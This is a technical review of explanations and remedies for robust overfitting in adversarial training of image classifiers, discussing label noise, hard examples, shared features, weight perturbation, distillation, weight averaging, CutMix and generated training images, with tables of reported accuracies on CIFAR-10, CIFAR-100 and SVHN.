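Robust overfitting occurs in the linear model without wrong labels, but labels may still contribute to it when networks train on real photographs. Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original. Several groups argue that this label is often too confident, so adversarial training creates label noise even in clean data. They report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus robust error.

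### Copied labels

Suppose a blurry photograph is labelled "cat", and the best possible classifier would give it a 90% chance of being a cat. An attack alters the image to make "cat" less likely, so the right probability for the altered image might be 80%, but the model is still trained to output 100%. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this mismatch as label noise. If the right probability is 90% for every altered image of a cat, labelling them all "cat" is roughly like having 10% of the labels wrong. Even a slight shift adds up because it affects every training image.

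They proved that, if the attacker targets the ideal classifier, the share $p$ of wrong labels satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \text{sampling error}$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that the ideal classifier gives to the assigned labels. $L$ limits how fast that probability changes as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature. For small perturbations the first term matters most, so the guaranteed noise grows with the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ and shrinks as the images become less ambiguous. If every label is certain, $q = 1$ and the bound does not guarantee any noise. This fits the objection that people would still see a cat in a clear photograph of one after a change of 8/255. The argument is most convincing for images that were already ambiguous.

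To separate the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training, Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. With large perturbations, such as 16/255, test error rose clearly partway through training. It did not rise when they trained on the original images or on images with random noise as large as 80/255. This suggests that altering images causes overfitting only if the alteration pushes them towards another class. The effect was probably exaggerated, because the perturbations were twice the usual size and the training set was a tenth of its usual size.

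In full adversarial training, overfitting disappeared when the perturbation limit was small. Overfitting also depended on data quality, as the bound suggests, in experiments using only the training images that a group of networks classified most confidently.

If label noise causes robust overfitting, robust error might eventually fall a second time, as ordinary test error sometimes does when many labels are wrong. Rice and colleagues had seen no sign of this in 200 epochs. Dong, Liu and Shang kept the learning rate fixed and trained for much longer, and the robust error of a fairly large network began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's robust error only rose after reaching its minimum, while a small network's fell throughout. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time. This similarity to ordinary training with noisy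 labels is indirect evidence that label noise is the cause.

A more direct test is to change the labels. Dong, Liu and Shang first trained one network adversarially, then used its predicted probabilities on altered images as part of the labels for a second network:

$$\text{new label} = \lambda \times \text{predicted probabilities} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{original label}$$

They also adjusted the predictions' confidence, and chose both this adjustment and $\lambda$ to best predict the labels of attacked validation images. The original labels are one-hot, with 100% on a single class. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for perturbations of up to 8/255.

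| Dataset | Labels | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 47.35 | 41.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened, standard settings | 48.76 | 46.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened, tuned settings | 49.05 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.79 | 19.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softened, tuned settings | 26.36 | 26.24 |

With tuned labels, the last checkpoint is almost as good as the best one, so early stopping provides almost no further benefit. The mismatched-label explanation is that an earlier checkpoint is more robust because the network has learned the classes but has not yet become overconfident about some images. However, softer labels also regularise the network in other ways, so their success does not prove that the original labels were wrong.

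### Images that every network finds hard

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, make a similar argument about one-hot labels. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and a classifier should not be fully confident about every altered version of them. Late in training, the network memorises the one-hot labels anyway and becomes less robust. The harm described in *How benign is benign overfitting?* came instead from labels that were wrong for the original images.

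Networks can memorise mismatched labels even in adversarial training. When Dong, Xu and colleagues replaced all of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones, TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but plain PGD training failed to learn the labels. In PGD training, a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient can change erratically between updates. TRADES avoids this at first because it mostly fits the unaltered images early in training. PGD training also succeeded when it started with unaltered images and gradually shifted to attacked ones.

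They offer two pieces of evidence that memorising one-hot labels causes robust overfitting. First, it did not occur with small perturbations, for which the original labels should be more suitable. Second, the same images tend to be hard for different networks. They trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the two rankings agreed on which of two images was harder in more than nine pairs out of ten. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the image rather than the training run, but a hard image can still have the right label.

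Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each unaltered image and penalises predictions on the altered image that differ greatly from that average. This makes it hard for the network to become confident late in training on images for which its predictions have long been uncertain. On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 41.8% to 49.6% at the last.

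### Training without the hardest images

If hard images cause the damage, removing them should help, even though it leaves less training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during training. After 90 epochs, they removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 training images and continued training, first cutting the learning rate at epoch 100. They measured robust accuracy at the best checkpoint with A³, a strong test attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

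| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5, so these images evidently help with classifying unaltered ones. Because the comparison uses best checkpoints, the robustness gain is in addition to what early stopping provides.

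The benefit of removing hard examples depends on the size of the attack. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of the images, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and by 0.7 with 4/255, but fell by 0.3 with 2/255. Removing more than about a fifth of the images was counterproductive at 8/255.

Some of the gain may also come from a change in the mix of classes, since hard images are much more common in some classes than in others. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of images overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.22%. The difference could arise because removing the same share from each class leaves in some of the hardest images, but the experiment does not rule out an effect of class balance. Both gains are small for a test set of 10,000 images.

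Training on hard images alone gives a much larger contrast. Each network in this table trained on only 10,000 images:

| Training images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

In ordinary training, the network learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest, but it learned almost nothing from them in adversarial training, where its robust accuracy was below the 10% expected from random guessing. The hard images therefore contain plenty of information about their classes, but an attack of this size can apparently erase or reverse nearly all of it.

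### When memorisation begins

Lee and colleagues then tracked the hardest and easiest training images through a 200-epoch run. When the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, accuracy on the attacked hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed after the cut. Both the rise and the fall were sharper with larger perturbation limits. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly after the cut. This suggests that an earlier checkpoint is more robust because the network has not yet memorised most of the hard images.

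To check whether the network was memorising, the researchers trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them. The first eventually classified up to 100% of these images correctly under attack, and the second classified none. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, even a network that had not trained on those images classified them with substantial accuracy. The second network's failure on the hardest images is partly expected, because these are by definition the images that networks most often get wrong. But the first network's near-perfect score still shows that its fit depended on having seen those particular images.

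Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels is more informative. These are the accuracies at the end of training:

| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82 | 46.07 |
| Random labels | 82.31 | 45.67 |
| Removed | 85.99 | 48.81 |

The correct labels of the hardest images were hardly better for robustness than random ones. When Lee and colleagues randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy kept falling during training. Together, these results strongly support the idea that hard images act like label noise in adversarial training. But the network trained without the hardest images still ended at 48.81% robust accuracy, three points below the best checkpoint of ordinary PGD training in the earlier experiment. Memorising the hardest tenth of the images therefore seems to explain only part of the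 decline.

Lee and colleagues also propose a simple model of the harm done by hard examples. Normal examples have one strong feature that survives attacks. Hard examples instead have a "memorisation feature", specific to each training set, that appears equally strong during training but is weak on new inputs. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples, adversarial training gives the two features weights in the ratio $m:n$. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy in this model falls as $n$ grows.

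The proof requires the classifier to have a fixed, non-zero bias, a constant that favours one class. As weight moves to the memorisation feature, the bias matters more and causes more mistakes. With a bias of zero, the formulas give the same accuracy for any number of hard examples. The two classes are equally common and mirror images, so there is no obvious reason for a bias. The theoretical model therefore adds little to the experiments.

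### Softening labels by difficulty

Removing images loses clean accuracy, and the right number to remove varies with the dataset and the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but soften the labels of the harder ones. They scale each image's difficulty to a number $s_i$ between 0 for the easiest and 1 for the hardest. The correct class then receives the probability

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)s_i$$

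and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the easiest image keeps its full label, an image with $s_i = 0.4$ gets 80% on the correct class, and the hardest gets 50%. The method computes difficulty on unaltered images during the first 90 epochs, so the softer labels are in place before the learning-rate cut.

They compared it with uniform label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the average probability on the correct class was about 90% for both methods.

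| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Hardest tenth removed | 86.44 | 52.56 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 |

Smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while uniform smoothing raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Smoothing by difficulty also gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-100, 6.8 on SVHN and 1.6 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.1 points. $\lambda$ did not need to be chosen precisely, since every value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave at least 53.2% robust accuracy with PGD training on CIFAR-10.

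The measured gain on SVHN depends on the test attack. Robust accuracy rose from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under A³. Most of the apparent gain under PGD came from making the gradient less useful to the attacker, which does not stop attacks that search in other ways.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving hard images less weight in the loss instead of softer labels. Robust accuracy rose to 53.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.1%. A hard image with little weight still trains the network towards full confidence, only more slowly, whereas a soft label lets the network learn from the image without becoming certain about it.

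### Blaming the easy examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They sorted CIFAR-10 images by the network's current loss on them under attack, and left those in certain ranges out of training. Robust accuracy still fell late in training when they removed high-loss images, but not when they removed low-loss images.

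One suggestion is that as a network becomes more robust, the attacks on some images become too weak to be useful for training, and that fitting these images further does harm. On this account, an earlier checkpoint is more robust because most attacks are still strong enough to challenge the network at that point.

In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues counted a loss below 1.5 as low. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, compared with 10% for guessing evenly among ten classes, so the network is still quite unsure about many of the "low-loss" images. Ignoring an image whenever its loss falls below the threshold also amounts to early stopping for that image alone, much like the separate training times that Fu and Wang gave to different examples. It is therefore not surprising that this prevents overfitting, whichever images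 cause it.

The disagreement with Lee and colleagues may also be smaller than it appears. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from images that reached a low loss only after the learning-rate cut, rather than from those whose loss was already low. An image that the network memorises after the cut moves from high loss to low loss, so it can count as hard in one study and as low-loss in the other. But if this explained the whole disagreement, removing high-loss images just before the cut should have helped more than it did. Moderately difficult images could explain the remaining difference if their loss was too low for them to be removed but the network still memorised them later. Ranking the images by both studies' criteria during a single run would show how much the two groups overlap.

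Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the loss of low-loss images instead of discarding them. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer residual network.

| Method | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Scaling up low losses | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Perturbing the weights | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

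Scaling up the losses removed the late decline but made the network much weaker under AutoAttack, so this result is poor evidence about what makes networks robust. The other method computes the update after briefly shifting the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on low-loss images. It improved robustness under both attacks. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) found that after 200 epochs, a network trained this way gave the correct class an average probability of only about 40% on its training images. The method therefore prevents confident fitting much as softer labels do. Adding temporal ensembling did not further improve robust accuracy, which suggests that the two methods correct largely the same problem.

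*Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a thesis that includes the work on low-loss images, later traced robust overfitting to the original images. If so, the perturbations are less central than they are in the explanation based on mismatched labels.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues' 2025 explanation concerns the features a network uses to recognise images rather than the images it fits. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels help the network tell an automobile from a cat, even under attack, but they also raise its score for "truck", and a one-hot "automobile" label penalises any probability given to another class. Early in training, using both kinds of feature reduces the loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying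 less on shared features, which makes it easier to attack. An earlier checkpoint is more robust because the network has not yet discarded the shared features.

To measure sharing, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, then compared the averages for every pair of classes. The positive similarities summed to 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last, so the average similarity over the 90 ordered pairs of ten classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. The sum barely changed between the best and last checkpoints when the perturbation limit was 2/255, or late in ordinary training.

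Wei and colleagues also solved a small linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. When the perturbation limit exceeds a certain threshold, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, although using them would always make the classifier more robust. Label smoothing raises that threshold. The model describes only the end of training, so it does not show that a network would learn the shared features first and drop them later.

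The measurements do not establish cause and effect either. In single-step training, the sum fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, when robustness collapsed for a different reason, so the sum may fall whenever a network loses robustness. A stronger test would force a network to keep its shared features and check whether it stayed robust.

### Where the explanations differ

Three of the most cited observations about robust overfitting fit every account: it is mild or absent with small perturbations, it usually gets worse after the learning rate falls, and softer labels reduce it. With small perturbations, the labels copied from the clean images are nearly right, fewer images are hard, and shared features do less harm. The noise-free linear model also predicts that regularisation helps less as attacks get weaker. A low learning rate lets a network fit finer details of any kind.

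The smaller rise in robust error for perturbations above 8/255 does not clearly distinguish the accounts. A simple label-noise account would predict more overfitting, since larger perturbations should make the labels worse, while Wei and colleagues find that networks learn fewer shared features in the first place. But the share of robust accuracy lost hardly changes, so there may be little to explain.

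The experiment with a fixed set of altered images favours mismatched labels over weakening attacks as the explanation for overfitting. The attacks did not adapt to the new network, yet it still overfitted. However, that network was not adversarially trained, so weakening attacks could still contribute to overfitting in adversarial training.

The comparison of smoothing methods suggests that particular images matter. If one-hot labels did harm mainly by penalising shared features, softening all labels equally should help substantially, as it does in the linear model of Wei and colleagues. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, it barely helped, but applying the same amount of smoothing mostly to hard images did help. Lee and colleagues' labels also spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, so they contain no information about similarities between classes, such as automobiles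 and trucks. Uniform smoothing helped more in the experiments of Dong, Xu and colleagues with a smaller network, where it raised final robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.8% to 44.4%, about a third of the gain from temporal ensembling, which treats each image differently.

The random-label experiment is the hardest for the other accounts to explain, because neither weak attacks nor lost shared features give a reason to expect that correct labels on the hardest images are no better for robustness than random ones. Yet removing those images recovered only about half of the gap between the final and best checkpoints. Some of the remaining decline may come from moderately hard images, and some may occur without label noise, as in the linear model.

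## Early stopping compared with explicit regularisers in adversarial training

If a network loses robustness late in training because it fits particular images too closely, a regulariser that makes such fitting harder should be able to replace early stopping. It could even do better, because the network could then learn from the whole run. The regularisers in common use in 2020 could not replace early stopping. Several later methods beat it, but some of them still depend on a well-chosen checkpoint.

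### The 2020 comparison

Rice and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with five regularisers in turn, using ten-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. Two were penalties: L1 adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and L2 is ordinary weight decay. Two altered the images. Cutout blanks out a random square, and mixup blends two images and their labels, for example 70% frog and 30% ship. The fifth added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives test errors in per cent, with each penalty or alteration at its best strength.

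| Method | Final robust error | Best robust error | Final clean error | Clean error at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 validation images | 46.9 | 46.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| L1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| L2 penalty | 55.2 or 51.4 | 46.4 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 | 23.0 | 17.2 |

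The final error for early stopping is that of the checkpoint with the lowest validation error, while for the other methods it is an average over the last five epochs. None of the other methods beat early stopping when trained to the end, and only extra data came close.

The final error for the L2 penalty is uncertain. Rice and colleagues report 55.2% in the published version and in one table of the preprint, but 51.4% in another preprint table. The table with 51.4% also lists a rise of 8.8 points from the best error, which fits only 55.2%. But they call L2 the best explicit regulariser, which would be true only at 51.4%, since L1 ended at 53.0%. Early stopping gives a lower error either way, but if the L2 figure is really 55.2%, the extra weight decay did almost nothing. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured a final error of 55.6%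 for the same kind of network with the usual weight decay, under a slightly stronger test attack.

Rice and colleagues found no penalty strength that removed the overfitting without making the network worse. With a weak penalty, robust error still rose late in training. Strong penalties removed the overfitting, so the training and test curves matched, but both curves settled at a higher error.

A likely reason is that a penalty on the weights affects everything the network learns. The network needs fairly large weights to classify attacked images at all, and later it uses large weights to memorise the hardest ones. A penalty strong enough to prevent the memorising also limits the useful learning. Early stopping can keep the useful learning and avoid most of the memorising, because most of the memorising happens later, after the learning-rate cut. In the linear models, a well-tuned ridge penalty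 did about as well as early stopping or slightly better, so these models are again a poor guide to deep networks.

Cutout and mixup, which alter the training images, came closer to matching early stopping. Cutout worked best with squares 14 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide. Robust error still rose late in training at every square size, though less with larger squares. With mixup, robust error fell throughout training, so mixup largely prevented overfitting. The 2.8-point gap between its best and final robust errors comes mainly from noise in the curve. But mixup's final clean error was five points higher than early stopping's, and its robust error was two points higher.

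The table's second column gives the error when each regulariser is combined with early stopping. For L2, cutout and mixup, the best errors are within 0.4 points of the 46.7% from early stopping alone. These differences are smaller than the standard error of a test on 10,000 images, which is half a point. Rice and colleagues also picked these checkpoints by their test error, which favours whichever method has the noisiest test-error curve.

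### Why extra data is the exception

With the extra photographs, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, an improvement of 6.5 points. The final average was 47.1%, but robust overfitting was not the main cause of the difference. The smoothed error curve was fairly flat, while the error at individual epochs varied over a range of almost ten points, even after the training error had levelled off.

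The low of 40.2% probably owes something to luck in training rather than in measurement. The lowest of many fluctuating values is bound to be well below their average, but chance in the choice of test images accounts for only about half a point. Some checkpoints really were several points better than their neighbours, and a validation set should be able to find one of them. Early stopping therefore helped here by avoiding the bad epochs of an unstable run, rather than the steady decline it usually avoids.

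Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained a wide residual network with TRADES and the same amount of extra data, 500,000 images. This eliminated robust overfitting, as robust accuracy did not decline after the learning-rate cut. The result fits the view that overfitting comes from memorising particular images, which is harder when there are eleven times as many.

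### Regularisers that the baseline already used

The "early stopping alone" baseline is slightly misnamed, because all these runs already used random crops of the images and a weight decay of 0.0005. Rice and colleagues therefore tested whether further regularisation can replace early stopping, but did not test early stopping without any explicit regularisation.

Early stopping does not replace ordinary augmentation such as random crops. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide network without any augmentation and used validation images to choose its checkpoint. Its robust error was 57.7%, compared with 46.3% for the same network with random crops. This difference of 11.4 points is larger than the 8.2 points that early stopping gained on a network of the same depth and width in the 2020 experiments, although the training and test methods differed.

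In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value of weight decay could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. Most later methods improve on an early-stopped baseline by less than that, so a fair comparison must use the same weight decay for the method and the baseline.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation, a regulariser that perturbs the network's weights to increase the loss on each training batch.

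1. Find perturbations of the images with PGD, as usual.
2. Find a small change $v$ to the weights that sharply raises the loss on those perturbed images. In each layer, $v$ may be at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of the weights, typically 0.5% or 1%.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights, but use it to update the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta + v)$$

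Training then favours weights whose loss stays low after a small change. If a network fits a difficult image only through a precise combination of many weights, shifting them by half a per cent may spoil the fit. Features that many images share should survive such a shift more easily. Yu and colleagues later applied a similar shift based only on the images with a low loss.

Wu, Xia and Wang tested the method on 18-layer networks with the same datasets and limits as Rice and colleagues. These are robust errors in per cent under 20 rounds of PGD, averaged over five runs:

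| Dataset | Limit | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | With weight perturbation, best | With weight perturbation, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 46.6 | 55.5 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 30.9 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
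| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 58.7 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 55.3 |

In every row, the final network trained with weight perturbation has a lower error than the best checkpoint of plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its error rises by less than a point after the minimum, so a user could skip early stopping with little increase in error. Early stopping still matters on SVHN. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, weight perturbation lowers the minimum error, but the error then rises by nearly 5 points, compared with about 2 without weight perturbation.

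Comparing final errors exaggerates what weight perturbation adds. In the CIFAR-10 row for the $\ell_\infty$ limit, it lowers the final error by 10.3 points, but stopping plain training at its best checkpoint already lowers it by 8.4. The difference between the two best checkpoints is 2.6 points. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise concludes that the gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. A small perturbation improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but a large one made it much worse, the same problem Rice and colleagues had with strong penalties.

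Unlike ordinary penalties, adversarial weight perturbation has a useful intermediate strength. Wu, Xia and Wang reran L1 and L2 penalties, cutout and mixup in the same setting, and none beat early stopping. Random changes to the weights also failed. To affect the loss surface as adversarial changes do, they had to be as large as the weights themselves, and at that size the network could hardly learn.

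Wu, Xia and Wang attribute the benefit to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change. During plain training, the loss surface became sharper as the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened. Among the methods they compared, early stopping produced the flattest surface but not the lowest robust error. The stopped network correctly classified only about 60% of its attacked training images, around 20 percentage points fewer than at the end of training. Flatness therefore indicates how far test accuracy falls short of training accuracy, and a network can have a small gap because it has learned little.

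On larger networks under AutoAttack, weight perturbation lowered robust error from 47.4% to 46.0% with PGD training and from 46.9% to 43.8% with TRADES. Clean error rose by half a point with PGD training and fell by 0.7 points with TRADES. With 500,000 extra images, the gain in robustness shrank to about half a point, and clean error rose by 1.4 points. The smaller gain is consistent with the method mostly removing overfitting, since extra data leaves less overfitting to remove. All these figures come from the checkpoint that performed best on the test set, chosen separately for each attack, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method.

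### Learning from an earlier network

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined two other remedies, distillation and weight averaging, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to match the predicted probabilities of a trained network (the teacher), which makes the student's outputs less extreme. In weight averaging, the final model uses the average of the weights from many points in the run, which smooths out changes from one update to the next. The released code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), requires the user to supply two pre-trained teachers.

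Distillation resembles the softened labels of Dong, Liu and Shang, which almost closed the gap between the best and last checkpoints. But it doesn't always work, and its success can depend on early stopping. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a student network trained with the predictions of a teacher, which was an earlier copy of itself. The student overfitted less when the teacher was the best checkpoint of a previous run, but more when it was the last checkpoint of that run. Distillation therefore still required choosing a checkpoint, but for the teacher instead of the student.

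A more robust teacher is not necessarily a better one either. To find out why, the researchers looked for training images that networks consistently fail to learn. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random starts each, and tested every network at its most robust epoch. The table shows how many of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images all 60 networks misclassified:

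| Architecture | Images that no network learned |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| 18-layer residual network | 5,217 |
| 28-layer wide residual network | 1,697 |
| 34-layer wide residual network | 1,559 |

Larger networks can therefore learn images that smaller ones cannot. A large teacher may assign high confidence to such an image because of a feature that the student cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising noise in the image. If the teacher's confidence is low, the student can match it without memorising the image. In the experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on these images was a good predictor of the student's robustness. The early-stopped teacher fits this account, since it has not yet memorised the hard images and so has low confidence on them.

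The paper also proves that confident teachers cause such memorisation in a two-layer network, but the theorem is weaker evidence for the explanation than the measurements are, because its conditions are far from the experiments. The proof assumes a limit on what the student can learn by barring it from using one feature. It also requires that the number of unlearnable examples grow no faster than the logarithm of the input dimension, and that logarithm is about 8 for a CIFAR-10 image. In the experiments, the 18-layer network had more than 5,000 such images.

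Some methods don't use a separate teacher. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) makes the same criticism of one-hot labels and replaces them with softer targets from an averaged copy of the network being trained. This removes the need for an earlier training run. However, the teacher changes during training, so its quality depends on whether the averaged copy avoids overfitting.

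### Averaging weights and mixing images

Rebuffi and colleagues showed when it does. They kept a running average $\theta'$ of the weights and updated it at every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.999$, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs at their batch size of 512. Averaging therefore cannot preserve the best checkpoint for long, because overfitted weights make up most of the average about ten epochs after the network starts to overfit. In their experiments with random crops, the averaged network was more robust than the latest weights, but its robustness also declined slowly after the learning-rate cut.

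They then combined averaging with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Extra augmentation had not improved on early stopping in earlier work, including the 2020 comparison. The table shows robust errors in per cent for a 28-layer wide network trained with TRADES and tested against a combination of attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack's strongest components.

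| Training images | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 57.7 | 50.3 |
| Random crops | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| CutMix | about 47.5 | 42.5 |

CutMix was no better than random crops without weight averaging, but about 3 points better with it. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing checkpoints from a single CutMix run. Robust accuracy stayed level after the learning-rate cut, but different checkpoints made different mistakes. Of the 10,000 attacked test images, three checkpoints each misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging the weights acts roughly like taking a vote among the checkpoints, which removes many of these mistakes. This helps most when the checkpoints are about equally good. When the network is overfitting, averaging over a longer period adds variety but also includes more bad checkpoints.

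The best length for the average supports this account. With random crops, robust accuracy was highest at $\tau = 0.9925$, which averages over only about one and a half epochs. With CutMix, it rose with the length of the average throughout the tested range.

The first row of the table does not fit so well. A network without augmentation should overfit most, yet averaging helped it by 7.5 points, the largest gain of the three. Perhaps it starts to overfit so early that its best checkpoint comes while the learning rate is still high. Large updates make the weights fluctuate at that stage, and averaging would smooth out the fluctuations. Averaging would then have two separate benefits, only one of which requires a run without overfitting.

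CutMix also requires a large enough network. With averaging in both cases, switching from random crops to CutMix had these effects:

| Network | Robust error (%) | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 49.5 → 47.7 | 16.9 → 19.4 |
| 28 layers, wide | 45.6 → 42.5 | 15.7 → 13.9 |
| 70 layers, wider | 42.8 → 39.9 | 14.0 → 12.8 |

The smallest network became more robust but lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy, while the larger networks improved on both measures. The gain in robustness also varied by dataset and was only 0.5 points on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little improvement on SVHN because its photographs often show several digits, so a pasted patch can easily add a misleading one.

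The augmentation strength that best prevents overfitting does not always give the best model. In mixup, the parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly images are blended. Rice and colleagues got their lowest final error without weight averaging at $\alpha = 1.4$, which often produces heavy blends. With weight averaging and early stopping, Rebuffi and colleagues found $\alpha = 0.2$ best, which leaves most images close to the originals. Larger values removed the decline late in training but left the network underfitted.

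When Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with weight averaging, robust accuracy rose until the end of training, so early stopping should have made little difference. They still used it, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on 1,024 held-out images attacked with 40 steps of PGD, and kept the better of two runs.

### Generated training images

CutMix only rearranges existing photographs, so its images remain close to the training set. An earlier version of the same work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), also used entirely new images from generative models. These models had learned only from the original training images. The best results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 were as follows:

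| Training data | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images with random crops | 42.9 |
| Original images with CutMix | 39.9 |
| With images from a diffusion model | 36.4 |
| With diffusion images and CutMix | 35.8 |
| With extra real photographs, from earlier work | 34.1 |

Generated images thus gave most of the benefit of real ones, even though the diffusion model was trained on no data that was unavailable to the classifier. The diffusion model can produce new combinations of what it has learned, and the classifier cannot memorise an image that appears only once or twice. The classifier's resistance to overfitting depends partly on the diffusion model not having overfitted, since one that fitted its training set perfectly would only reproduce the original photographs.

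*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) used 50 million generated images, a thousand for every original. An ordinary 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 processes only 10 million images, so the generated set could supply a different image every time. Training would then resemble a single pass through a very large dataset, which gives the network little opportunity to memorise anything.

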